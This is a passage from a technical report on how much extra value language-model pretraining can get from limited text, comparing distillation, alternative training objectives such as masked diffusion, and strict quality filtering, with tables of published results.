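L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N the number of student parameters and D the number of tokens in the distillation run. The constants differ from Chinchilla's. The factor g depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would have reached without the teacher. As the student grows and trains on more text, the bracket shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

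Distillation beat ordinary training at modest token budgets, but ordinary training always did better once the student had enough text. The number of tokens at which ordinary training overtakes distillation rises with the size of the student. With unlimited text, ordinary training reaches the best loss possible for the student's size, which distillation matches only if the teacher is exactly right for the student. Making the teacher stronger eventually made the student worse, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for the student to imitate.

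Lu and Liu provide enough data to convert the gain into tokens. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. As a reference curve, they also trained ordinary models of the student's size on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The best teachers lowered perplexity by 4.3%, from 12.2 to about 11.65. An ordinary model would need about 72 billion tokens to do as well, so the data-efficiency multiplier is about 1.4.

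Gains were larger outside the training distribution. Perplexity on 11 other collections, including code, court cases and scientific papers, fell by up to 8.9%, and scores on 15 benchmarks rose by up to 4.3%. Both gains correspond to a multiplier of roughly 1.6 or 1.7, though this conversion is less reliable for averages over such different tests.

The saving may shrink as the student's budget grows, as Busbridge and colleagues' law predicts. When Lu and Liu trained both teacher and student on 300 billion tokens, the student's perplexity fell by at most 0.9%, equivalent to training on about 1.1 times as much text. But they tried only α = 0.2 at this budget, and their strong teachers had worked best at around 0.8, so the test probably understates the gain. Even 300 billion tokens is only about a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

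Developers have nonetheless adopted the method. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models as families that did better with distillation during pretraining than with ordinary training, and cite one 2024 study that found the opposite. Meta said in April 2025 that it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Maverick was reportedly trained on 22 trillion tokens, which suggests that Meta used distillation to get a better model of Maverick's size rather than to train on less text.

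Nvidia claimed a far larger saving in 2024. It cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 and 4 billion parameters, then used the original as the teacher to distill the smaller versions. It reported needing up to 40 times fewer tokens per model than training from scratch. These students started with parameters from the teacher, so they already had much of its knowledge before distillation. Nvidia put the compute saving for the whole family, including the original model, at only 1.8 times.

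### Tokens, compute and parameters

Distillation can save parameters or compute without saving any text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT, so it used just as much unique text. The 3% also leaves out BERT's own training, which brings the total to 103% of BERT's training compute.

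It can also save text while costing more compute, because the teacher has to make a prediction for every token the student trains on. That takes about two operations per teacher parameter, against six per student parameter for training. If distillation multiplies the value of the text by m, it saves compute only when

m > 1 + N_T/(3·N_S)

where N_T and N_S are the teacher's and student's parameter counts. A teacher of the student's size has to give a multiplier of at least 1.33. The table applies this to five of Lu and Liu's teachers, with multipliers read off their ordinary runs. The last column adds up the text for both models, which is an upper limit because their random samples of the corpus may have overlapped.

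| Teacher | Teacher's tokens | Change in student's perplexity | Multiplier | Multiplier needed to save compute | Text for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 billion parameters | 80 billion | −4.3% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 130 billion |
| 3.8 billion | 50 billion | −3.0% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 100 billion |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | −3.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 350 billion |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | −1.0% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 100 billion |
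| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | +0.3% | below 1 | 1.1 | 100 billion |

Distillation did not clearly save compute in any of these runs, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that it saves compute when a teacher already exists, but only for students below the crossover point. Distillation is therefore more useful to developers limited more by text than by compute.

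Training on teacher-written text is easier because it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that this is distillation with one sampled word in place of the full distribution. Sampling brings back the noise in the kettle example, so the student loses the advantage of seeing every probability.

In on-policy distillation, a newer variant used mostly after pretraining, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which might never appear in text the teacher wrote. Generating new text after every update takes a lot of compute, and much of the 2026 work tries to avoid it. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) proposes an objective that lets a developer reuse old outputs, and *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) concludes that a stored set of the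 student's outputs is often the better choice. These methods need prompts rather than documents, so they save little of the text that pretraining uses.

### Counting the teacher's text

The best distilled student and its teacher together used up to 130 billion tokens (last column of the table) to reach a loss that an ordinary model of the student's size reaches with about 72 billion. A developer with 100 billion tokens and no teacher would do better to train the small model on all of them, which lowers perplexity by 8%, almost twice the best gain from distillation.

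Busbridge and colleagues found the same for compute. When they included the teacher's training in the compute budget, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size. They argue this is expected, since otherwise imitating a model of the data would work better than learning from the data directly.

A follower who can use someone else's teacher doesn't have to train one, and can reach an existing level of ability with less text. The first developer to reach that level has no such teacher. If the leader needs 50 trillion tokens and distillation lets ten followers reach the same level with 35 trillion each, reaching it first still takes 50 trillion.

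How much a student learns from a teacher depends on how much text the teacher trained on, as well as on how good the teacher is. Lu and Liu's 8-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 50 billion tokens, had a much lower loss than their 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 300 billion. But the smaller teacher helped the student slightly more on the 11 other collections (7.6% against 7.3%). Lu and Liu attribute such results to the wider range of text the smaller teacher had trained on.

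### When a teacher helps the leader

Instead of overtraining a small, cheap model, leading developers can train a large teacher on less text and then distill it into a small one.

The corrected Chinchilla constants give an idea of the possible saving. A model with 170 billion parameters matches Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 with 0.7 trillion tokens, half of what Chinchilla used. A model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, would reach a loss of 1.99 on that text. Training the larger model and then distilling it into the smaller one on the same tokens takes about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice Chinchilla's compute.

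The amount of text saved depends on how much of the 0.02 gap the student closes. Lu and Liu's students closed about an eighth of the gap to the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 80 billion tokens, and about a fifth of the gap to the teacher of their own size trained on 300 billion. A student that closes a fifth of the gap does as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.1 times as much text. Kim and colleagues' student kept 83% of its ensemble's gain, which would give a text multiplier of about 1.75, but their corpus was tiny and the student trained on 50 generated tokens for every real one. Until someone tests long distillation at scale, a multiplier of 1.0 to 1.2 is more plausible for the largest general corpora.

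A developer can also use its previous model as the teacher for a larger successor. Lu and Liu tested this with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, both trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity got 0.6% worse on the training distribution but improved by 4.8% on the other collections, and benchmark scores rose by 1.8%. An old model may therefore help its successor generalise even when it can't lower the main training loss.

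Part of that gain probably came from documents that only the teacher had trained on. A leading developer's new corpus usually contains most of the text its previous model trained on, so using that model as the teacher would add less new information. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a teacher fitted to the same finite dataset leads the student to the same end point as ordinary training. Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of models that did better than ordinary training, but their corpus was small enough for the models to overfit, which frontier models are much less likely to do.

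### Access to other developers' models

Developers with weaker models depend on leading developers to let them use a stronger model as a teacher, and leading developers have become less willing. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Developers can also withhold the probabilities their models assign to each word, which leaves rivals with only the text.

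Even on Anthropic's figures, 16 million exchanges averaging 2,000 tokens would hold only 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 45 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash. That much text can teach a model to write code or reason through a problem, but it can't replace a pretraining corpus. Cutting off access would therefore slow followers' progress on such skills but wouldn't much change how much human text they need.

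Models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's and Meta's, are harder to restrict. Anyone with enough chips can run them and read every probability, so a follower can always distil from the best open model. That model sets the ability followers can reach using a teacher's full probabilities.

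## Can another training objective teach more per token?

Distillation adds a teacher's probabilities to next-token prediction. A developer without a teacher can still change the objective, which is the task the model is trained to do. A different objective might teach the model more from the same text.

### What next-token prediction leaves out

Next-token prediction turns a proof of 500 tokens into about 500 exercises, one for each token. In principle these exercises cover everything, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

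P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁)·P(x₂ | x₁)·…·P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that got every next-token probability right would capture all the statistical structure of text, including how the end of a proof depends on its beginning. Another objective can therefore help only because the corpus is finite and training is imperfect.

Ordinary training has several weak points. It weights every token equally, so the second half of a common word counts as much as the result of a calculation. The model never practises predicting an earlier word from later ones. The text leaves out the author's reasoning between two lines of the proof. Each further epoch repeats the same 500 exercises with the same answers, which makes them easy to memorise.

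### Several tokens at once, or only some of them

Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model extra output layers that predict several future tokens at each position. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, than a comparable next-token model. The extra layers are a small part of the network, so they add little compute.

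DeepSeek used the idea at frontier scale in its 2024 model V3, which has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A small added module predicts the token after next. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, the module raised most benchmark scores but barely changed the loss on held-out text, so the data-efficiency multiplier measured by loss was about 1. Those models had plenty of fresh text and little chance to overfit, so a better-regularized baseline would probably not have changed the result. The module also speeds up generation, which alone may justify using it. Entrants in the Slowrun contest used the same extra loss on scarce text, but only as one of many changes.

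*Rho-1* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on selected tokens. A reference model, trained on a small high-quality collection, scores each token. The method counts the loss only on tokens where the model being trained does much worse than the reference, because the model can still learn from those. After continued training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, a 7-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeekMath, which had trained on about 500 billion.

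The apparent 33-fold saving is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two models started from different pretrained models and the reference model had learned partly from text written by GPT models. Much of the gain therefore comes from selecting better text, token by token. Weight decay matters little here, because the baseline was ordinary training on the same text without much repetition. Both the model and the reference model still have to process every token, so the method uses slightly more compute per token read.

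### The thoughts behind the text

Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a written text as the short result of a longer process of thinking. If x is the text and z the thoughts behind it, then

P(x) = Σ P(z)·P(x | z)

where the sum runs over all the thoughts that could have led to the text. They had a stronger model write plausible thoughts for passages of mathematical text, then continued the pretraining of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on thoughts and passages together. Its score on the MATH benchmark reached 25.4%, against 5.7% after training on the same raw text alone.

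The stronger model may have supplied mathematics that the passages didn't contain, as with other synthetic text. A second version avoids this by having the model learn from its own thoughts. The model writes several candidate thoughts for each passage, favours those that make the passage more probable, trains on the result and repeats the process. A leading developer could use this version because, like the bootstrapped documents of Yang and colleagues, it doesn't need a stronger model.

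Reinforcement learning can train the same skill without any written thoughts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Microsoft researchers had a 14-billion-parameter model reason before predicting a token and rewarded it when the prediction matched the text. Nvidia's *RLP* (2025) uses a finer reward, the increase in the probability of the actual continuation when the model has reasoned first:

reward = ln P(continuation | text, thought) − ln P(continuation | text)

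Nvidia reported a 17% relative gain on a set of mathematics and science tests for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with a baseline given the same later training. Both projects started from pretrained models, so they don't show what the objective would do from scratch. Converting either gain into a text multiplier would require ordinary training runs on more text. The method also takes much more compute, because the model has to generate many tokens of reasoning for each stretch of text it learns from.

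Predicting internal representations is the objective that differs most from predicting words. Yann LeCun has long argued that a model should predict a summary of what comes next, as represented inside a network, rather than every detail. *LLM-JEPA* (2025), which he co-wrote, adds such a loss to next-token prediction. The model predicts the representation of one version of some content, such as a database query, from that of another, such as the same request in English. Most of the tests involved fine-tuning existing models on small sets of such pairs, and each example needs extra passes through the network. Ordinary web text seldom comes in matched pairs, and there is no good measurement of how much data this objective would save in pretraining.

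### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion changes the objective completely and has the largest claimed gain when text is scarce. For every passage, the training program picks a masking share r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model sees what is left, on both sides of each gap, and predicts the hidden tokens:

L = −(1/r)·Σ ln P(hidden token | visible tokens)

The factor 1/r stops heavily masked passages from dominating the loss. The model generates text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds.

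A ten-token passage gives an autoregressive model ten prediction tasks, but it can be masked in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a diffusion model rarely trains on the same task twice, even after hundreds of epochs.

Diffusion models use compute less efficiently than ordinary ones when the text is fresh. Earlier studies found that they needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss in a single epoch. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to models with up to 11 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens. It found that diffusion models do best with two to five times as many tokens as ordinary models at the same compute. At 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the best split was 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter.

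Training repeatedly on the same text reverses the ranking of diffusion and ordinary (autoregressive) models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, from a team mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 100 models of each kind. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. By the loss formula used for the ensembles, that difference is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much text. The diffusion model also scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks, including SciQ, a set of science questions, where it scored 68.7% against 58.1%.

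The team also fitted the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to both families. The constant R*, which sets how fast repeated data loses value, was about 32 for ordinary models and 500 for diffusion models.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) claimed a larger gain in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained each 1-billion-parameter model on 96 billion tokens, including repeats, and varied the number of unique tokens from 0.5 to 96 billion. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion, so they put the gain at more than threefold. With more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion models did not overtake the ordinary ones within 96 billion tokens of training.

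In a longer run, the same kind of model trained for 480 epochs on one billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for the ordinary model. In the largest experiment, two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests.

Ni and colleagues also found that larger ordinary models did worse on the same billion tokens, while larger diffusion models did better. The worst of the ordinary models was a mixture of experts with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active.

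### Why diffusion gains from repetition

Diffusion models may learn more because they predict words in every order, or they may just overfit less because random masking keeps changing the input.

The Carnegie Mellon team favours token order as the explanation for diffusion's lower loss. It trained ordinary models on the same text in its normal order and in up to 15 random rearrangements, and with all 16 orders the loss came close to diffusion's. Randomly hiding input tokens from an ordinary model did not lower the loss in the team's tests.

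Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found the opposite. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. In one version they masked the input as in diffusion but kept next-token prediction. For the passage A B C D, the model receives A, a blank and C, and is still trained to predict B, C and D.

| Training method | Average score on six benchmarks |
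|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with diffusion-style masked input | 48.0% |
| Full diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Masked input alone gave 92% of diffusion's gain over the ordinary model, and stronger weight decay or dropout gave more than diffusion did.

How tokens are masked seems to matter. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for each passage. When they fixed the rate at 10%, the model still overfitted, but at 30% or 50% it did not. Ni and colleagues tried only fixed rates and found 10% best, but their models still performed well below diffusion. They also tried dropout, which helped but didn't close the gap. Their models had one parameter per unique token, five times the ratio in Gao's, so they probably needed stronger regularization than any single dropout rate could give.

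Other teams have refined the masking. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that replacing tokens with random ones works better than blanking them out at the same rate, and that a 15% rate gives the lowest loss. Its ordinary model, trained on a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount of text, overfitted after epoch 16. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) argues that uniform masking from the start can disrupt early training, and guides the masking by each token's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty.

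### Diffusion against a well-regularized model

Both large diffusion studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for their ordinary models, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for scarce text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (June 2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with the regularization corrected. They trained on 100 million tokens of DCLM web text and tuned the ordinary models' epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each model size. The diffusion models used the same tuned weight decay and otherwise kept the Carnegie Mellon settings.

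| Method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

At 257 million parameters, switching to diffusion with weak weight decay was equivalent to training on about 1.9 times as much text, by the earlier loss formula. Keeping the ordinary objective and tuning its regularization was equivalent to about 3.1 times as much. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of diffusion's reported advantage is explained by weak regularization of the ordinary models.

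That is convincing for these sizes, but it doesn't quite settle the question. A diffusion model's measured loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two strongly regularized families may have about the same true loss. The ordinary model's lead also shrinks from 0.11 at 140 million parameters to 0.02 at 664 million, and a larger diffusion model might overtake it. The diffusion models were also tuned less.

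Ni and colleagues raise a different objection, that loss is a bad measure of an overfitted model. As an ordinary model memorizes its corpus, it becomes overconfident and its loss on new text rises. But in their runs, the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers kept widening, so benchmark scores continued to improve. The best reply is the 0.6-billion-parameter experiment, in which a well-regularized ordinary model beat diffusion on benchmarks too.

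Diffusion models need far more compute than ordinary ones. The diffusion runs at 257 million parameters lasted up to 500 epochs, while the tuned ordinary model needed 16, about a thirtieth of the training compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as much training compute to reach its full potential. Generating text also takes more compute. With one round of filling in for every token written, a diffusion model takes 16 times as many operations as an ordinary one for 16 tokens and 4,700 times as many for 4,096. Using fewer rounds reduces the number of operations, and chips can do much of the work in parallel.

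### Masking as an extra loss

Xu and colleagues then asked whether masking could still add something to a well-regularized ordinary model. Their method, masked-input regularization, trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with random blanks:

L = L_next(intact text) + 0.4·L_next(masked text)

L_next is the ordinary next-token loss, and the share of tokens masked varies randomly between 0 and 50% from passage to passage. The model has the usual architecture and generates text as usual. Training runs for the same number of epochs as the baseline, but each step takes about twice the compute.

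The team explains the effect with a simplified model of memorisation. A passage contains details that identify it, such as an unusual user name, and patterns that recur elsewhere, such as grammar. A large enough model can fit its training text by recognising the identifying details alone, in which case it learns nothing that transfers. Masking sometimes hides those details but leaves the patterns visible, so the model has to use the patterns.

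Masked-input regularization lowered the loss in all five repeats at every model size. The gain grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. It also helped on computer code, though its settings were tuned only on web text. Much of the improvement came from predicting common tokens in messy contexts, such as a comma or a closing bracket after a foreign name.

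Benchmark results are weaker evidence. The 1.4-billion-parameter model gained 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the baseline had scored 45.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The other changes were small.

### What the masked inputs are worth in text

To convert the gains into text, Xu and colleagues trained 20 well-regularized models, at five sizes and four corpus sizes from 100 to 400 million tokens, and fitted a new scaling law called SoftQ:

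L = E + (A·N^(-ρ) + B·U^(-ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

N is the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The constant α sets how fast the loss falls, and ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor shifts from parameters to text. The Chinchilla law adds a penalty for small models to one for scarce text, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. SoftQ combines the two penalties before applying the outer exponent, so large models gain more from extra text than small ones. With the fitted constants, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 for a 72-million-parameter model and by 0.44 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

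SoftQ fitted the runs much better than the Chinchilla law, with a typical error of 0.008 against 0.027. When the team fitted both laws without the 400-million-token runs, SoftQ predicted those runs with an error of 0.006 and Chinchilla with 0.031. SoftQ also fitted the runs of Kim and colleagues best.

The team then extrapolated both methods to models of unlimited size. The baseline's loss follows 0.306 + 2.249·U^(-0.125), with U in billions. At 400 million tokens, masked inputs gave an extrapolated loss of 2.748, which the baseline would reach with 516 million tokens. The multiplier is

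516/400 ≈ 1.29

It was 1.34 at 200 million tokens and 1.28 at 300 million, but only 1.06 at 100 million. The earlier loss formula also gives about 1.1 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model that the team actually trained on 100 million tokens.

The law's constants can't be used to extrapolate to large corpora. At 10 trillion tokens, the baseline curve gives a loss of about 1.0, far below the floors of 1.8 to 1.9 in the other fits. Fitted to the runs of Kim and colleagues, the same law has a floor of 2.44 instead of 0.31. The law interpolates well, but runs of this size barely constrain its floor.

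### Objectives at frontier scale

Compute is the main obstacle to diffusion on large corpora. The Carnegie Mellon team found that the compute at which diffusion catches up with ordinary training grows with the number of unique tokens:

C = 192·U^2.17

The formula gives a threshold of about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 3.5 × 10³⁰ for 10 trillion, which is 7,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. It may be too pessimistic, since it gives 10²⁴ FLOP for the 10 billion tokens of Python code, and Ni and colleagues saw diffusion overtake on programming tests within about 1.5 × 10²². But even if the true threshold were 70 times lower at every size, 10 trillion tokens would still take 100 times Grok 4's compute. The ordinary models in both studies were also poorly regularized, which may have made them easier for diffusion to overtake.

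Masked-input regularization takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but its benefit depends on having many parameters per token. At 0.7 parameters per unique token, it lowered loss by 0.006, equivalent to only about 1.5% more text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has just 0.05 parameters per unique token. For the largest general corpora, the evidence on scarce text therefore supports a multiplier of at most 1.0 to 1.1 from changing the objective. For a small specialized collection, masked inputs could provide a further multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3 on top of strong weight decay. Training on inferred thoughts might help more than either, particularly for mathematics, but a fair estimate would require training a model from scratch, without a stronger teacher, and comparing it with one trained on well-repeated text.

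## Does strict quality filtering save tokens or waste them?

Repetition, ensembles, rewriting and new objectives all start from a corpus that the developer has already filtered. A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it. A small training run never uses up what remains, so strict filtering has almost no downside. A very large run uses it up, and the developer must then repeat the good text or accept worse text.

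### From web pages to training text

Filtering usually takes four steps. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code, deduplication removes copies, simple rules reject pages that are probably useless, and a classifier ranks the rest by quality. The order varies, but developers tend to run the faster checks early so that the slower ones have less text to process.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied three common rules separately to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. Keeping only English pages left 28.2% of the tokens, rejecting pages with too many repeated lines or phrases left 45.3%, and requiring at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", left 50.4%. The RefinedWeb recipe, which combines these rules with several similar ones, left 13%. The three rules alone would have left about 6% if they caught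 unrelated pages, but a bad page usually breaks more than one rule. The DCLM-Baseline recipe, from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), adds deduplication and a classifier to those rules and left 2.1%.

To train a quality classifier, a developer needs a small collection of good text and a sample of ordinary web pages. For DCLM-Baseline, the good text was simple explanations from Reddit and synthetic instructions with answers. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart and scores every page, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring share. A large language model could also score the pages, but it would take far more compute.

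The best possible classifier of this kind gives a page the score

s = p_ref/(p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is the probability of finding such a page in the reference collection and p_web the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A page therefore scores well if it is unusual for the web, even if it is not typical of the reference collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested the effect on models with 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally raised their scores on a set of school science questions, but it often raised their loss on the reference collection, sometimes above that of a model trained on unfiltered text. They conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad pages. It can also pick up accidental features. With one reference collection of short texts, it learned to prefer short pages. *A Survey on Large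 Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) adds that classifiers may discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

The table shows how much text the best-known open corpora keep. The MMLU scores are for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens each, and come from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The FineWeb figures come from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025). The shares for FineWeb and Nemotron-CC are rough because they assume a source as large as DCLM's, which was 240 trillion tokens.

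| Corpus | Tokens | Share kept | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, DCLM's version | 24 trillion | 10% of the source | MMLU 54.6%, the baseline for DCLM |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% of the source | MMLU 63.1% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion, 1.9 trillion of it rewritten | about 2% of the source, leaving out rewritten text | MMLU 60.8% for the whole corpus, 67.2% for its high-quality part |
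| FineWeb | 15 trillion | about 6% of the source | With FineWeb-Edu, best of the public corpora in its creators' tests |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 9% of FineWeb | See FineWeb |
| Ultra-FineWeb | about 1 trillion in English | 7% of FineWeb | Beat FineWeb-Edu in small runs |

Filtering helps most on MMLU. DCLM's classifier raised the average score across ten benchmarks only from 63.3% to 64.8%, and it did not improve scores on HellaSwag or a trivia test.

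These corpora also contain less distinct text than their sizes suggest. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that near-copies made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. If the full corpus resembles the larger version, its 3.8 trillion tokens include only about 0.6 trillion distinct ones. But removing the copies doesn't clearly help. Pages that many sites copy tend to be better than average, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a deduplicated sample scored 28.5% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for one trained on a random sample.

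### How much better must the kept text be?

Suppose that a filter keeps one token in ten, and that the run is long enough to use the unfiltered text exactly once. The developer must then train on the filtered text for ten epochs. If a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, each kept token does the work of

1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 fresh tokens of the same quality

while the unfiltered run gets ten raw tokens for the same compute. The filtered text wins only if each kept token is worth more than 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 raw ones. If repeats are worth 0.8, the threshold falls to 1.2, and if they are worth a quarter, it rises to 3.1. One half is a fair assumption for ten epochs only in heavily overtrained models, because Chai and Xiong found that repeats lose value sooner when a model trains on fewer tokens per parameter.

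A comparison by Mizrahi and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary tokens a kept token is worth. Their filter, which ranks pages by similarity to benchmark questions, saved a factor of 4.7 in compute over RefinedWeb and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline, so DCLM-Baseline saved about 4.7/1.8 ≈ 2.6 over RefinedWeb. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, a kept token is worth √2.6 ≈ 1.6 ordinary ones. If the whole gain goes to tokens, it is worth 2.6. The same calculation for Nemotron-CC gives 1.4 to 1.9. The threshold of 1.8 falls inside both ranges, so these estimates don't settle whether a tenfold filter is worth using.

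Whether strict filtering saves or wastes tokens depends on the length of the training run. The next table compares DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, using the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues (with R* = 15.4) to estimate the value of repeated data.

| Training tokens | Epochs of DCLM-Baseline | Epochs of RefinedWeb | Value a DCLM-Baseline token needs, in RefinedWeb tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
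| 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 45 trillion (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 12 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 200 trillion | 53 | 8 | 2.7 |

By this estimate, strict filtering is still worthwhile at the size of the largest disclosed runs but stops being worthwhile before 200 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out any harm from repetition, and the near-copies in DCLM-Baseline raise its real number of repeats. The switch to looser filtering should therefore come at a smaller run size than the table implies.

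### Scaling laws for filtering

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this trade-off for models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. When models trained on 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the unfiltered one by an average of 7.5 percentage points over 18 tasks. The unfiltered set did better beyond about 450 million pairs, when the model had gone through the filtered set about 35 times.

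Their law starts from an ordinary learning curve, in which the error after n examples is

y = a·n^b + d

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, and a and b are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more each example teaches. They assume that it shrinks towards zero with each repeat:

b_(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

where k is the number of earlier passes and τ the number of passes after which an example has lost half its value. The best tenth of the data started with b = −0.18, and the tenth that ranked fourth started with −0.10. After four epochs, the best tenth had fallen below the starting value of the fourth. A half-life of about 4.7 epochs would produce that, since 0.18 × (1/2)^(4/4.7) ≈ 0.10.

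When a developer mixes several groups of data of different quality, the average starting value falls, but the model trains on each example fewer times, so the mixture loses value more slowly. Goyal and colleagues could therefore predict the best mixture from curves fitted to each group alone. The best choice was the top 10% up to about 100 million training pairs, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that. The law does not transfer directly to language models, because image-caption training compares every example in a batch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows faster than the pool.

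### Evidence from language models

Fang and colleagues trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens, either as one epoch of RefinedWeb or as ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the best tenth of RefinedWeb. With the usual weight decay, the ten-epoch model averaged 0.489 on 22 benchmark tasks. Doubling the weight decay raised its score to 0.523, enough to beat the single epoch of RefinedWeb. DCLM-Baseline also did better at smaller compute budgets, but it did worse when the number of unique tokens fell too far below the compute-optimal amount. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would beat many epochs of DCLM-Baseline.

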